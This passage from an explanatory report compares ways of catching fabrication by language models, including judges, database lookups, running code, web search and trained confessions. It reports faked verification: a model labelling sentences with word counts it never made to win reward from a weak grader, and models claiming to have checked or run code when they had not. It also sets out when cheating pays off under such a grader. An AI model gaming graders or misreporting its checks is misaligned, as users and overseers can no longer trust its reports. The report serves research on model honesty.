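The judge used to calculate these rates can also make mistakes. In a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content. It also works from at most about 1,500 words of retrieved text, so it may miss a supporting passage. Checking content takes more work than searching for a title, and the annotation took around ten hours.

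A bibliographic database is a narrower tool than web search. It can show that a title has no match or that a DOI belongs to another paper, and a program can look up every reference this way whether or not the model seems uncertain. The lookup may wrongly reject a recent or obscure publication that the database lacks, and it cannot detect a false description of a real paper.

Running the code tests some claims directly. One of Fan and colleagues' examples of a hallucination is a call to Python's json.loads with an invented option for ignoring comments, which causes an error when it runs. Running the code can catch invented function calls like this, which a search of the package registry would miss, and they were more common in the tests than invented packages or installation commands. But a program that calculates the average age of 300 invented patients runs without error, and an invented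 package will install if an attacker has registered its name.

Gathering outside evidence also takes time and money. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* lists inefficient use of resources among the weaknesses of methods that search the web. Reading full texts takes even more, but a search that checks only a paper's title misses claims the paper doesn't support.

### Asking for an honest report afterwards

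A model's statement that it has checked something is also generated text. If a prompt ends with "confirm that you have verified every reference", the model is likely to say it has, whether or not it checked any. Earlier examples include the draft in which GPT-5.6 Sol described an equation as computed and verified, and o3's accounts of running code on a laptop.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives an example of a faked check. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", as if it had counted the words. The weaker model grading the task could not count reliably, so the labels helped earn a reward.

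OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with a second output called a confession. On request, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. In the letter example, the confession reported that the word counts were wrong.

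*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could work even if the second grader is also easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. If a false denial in the confession would also succeed half the time, an honest admission earns more if the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to exactly where it cheated. In the word-count experiment, the weak grader became worse at judging the letters during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

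Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of failures, so a model that broke its instructions in 10% of cases and admitted half of those failures would have a rate of 5%. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept on a limited scale.

Confessions are limited as a way to detect fabrication because almost all the failures they missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. A confession can reveal that a check never took place, because the conversation shows what the model did, but it is much less likely to reveal that a birthday is false when the model produced it as if it had learned it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may report honestly on the points it is asked about and leave out problems that nobody thought to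 include.

Prompting an ordinary model to confess is less reliable than training it to do so. Barak and colleagues found that training made a model more likely to state clearly that it had failed when it had misbehaved, but made little difference when it had behaved well. Ordinary models may also admit to too much. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 of 40 questions by admitting to inventing citations, although nobody had trained it to invent them. Two Qwen models each did so for 1 of 40. Some of these admissions could be true, since models invent citations without special training. But Llama was about as ready to admit to three unrelated traits, including a bias towards animal welfare, which suggests that it tends to agree with accusations in general.

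A record from outside the model is better evidence that it checked an answer than the model's own report of checking. A tool log shows whether a search took place, and a quoted passage lets a reader look for the words in the source. The table compares what each method consults and what it can miss. The gains come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it consults | Measured result | Cost | Errors it misses |
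|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model's parameters and its draft | GPT-4, school mathematics: 95.5% → 91.5% right. Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT puzzles: 75.6% → 93.6% | One or two extra calls per round | Facts the model has no second way to derive |
| Chain-of-Verification | The model's parameters, with the draft hidden in most versions | Llama 65B, biographies: 55.9% → 71.4% of facts supported | 27 calls for 12 questions in the fullest version | Mistakes that the model repeats when asked separately |
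| Repeated sampling | Agreement among the model's own answers | GPT-3.5, school mathematics: 76.7% → 88.2% right with nine votes | One call per sample, plus comparisons | Errors that recur in most samples |
| Web search | Online documents | Claude Opus 4.5, HalluHard: 60.0% → 30.2% hallucinated | Searches and reading full texts | Unsupported details attributed to a real source |
| Database lookup | Records of publications or packages | No comparable figure | One lookup per item | False descriptions of real items |
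| Running code | The behaviour of the program | No comparable figure | A safe environment and suitable tests | Invented data, and errors in code that the tests do not reach |
| Confession | The model's account of its own answer | GPT-5 Thinking: unconfessed failures in 4.4% of all cases | Special training and a second output | Mistakes the model did not notice |
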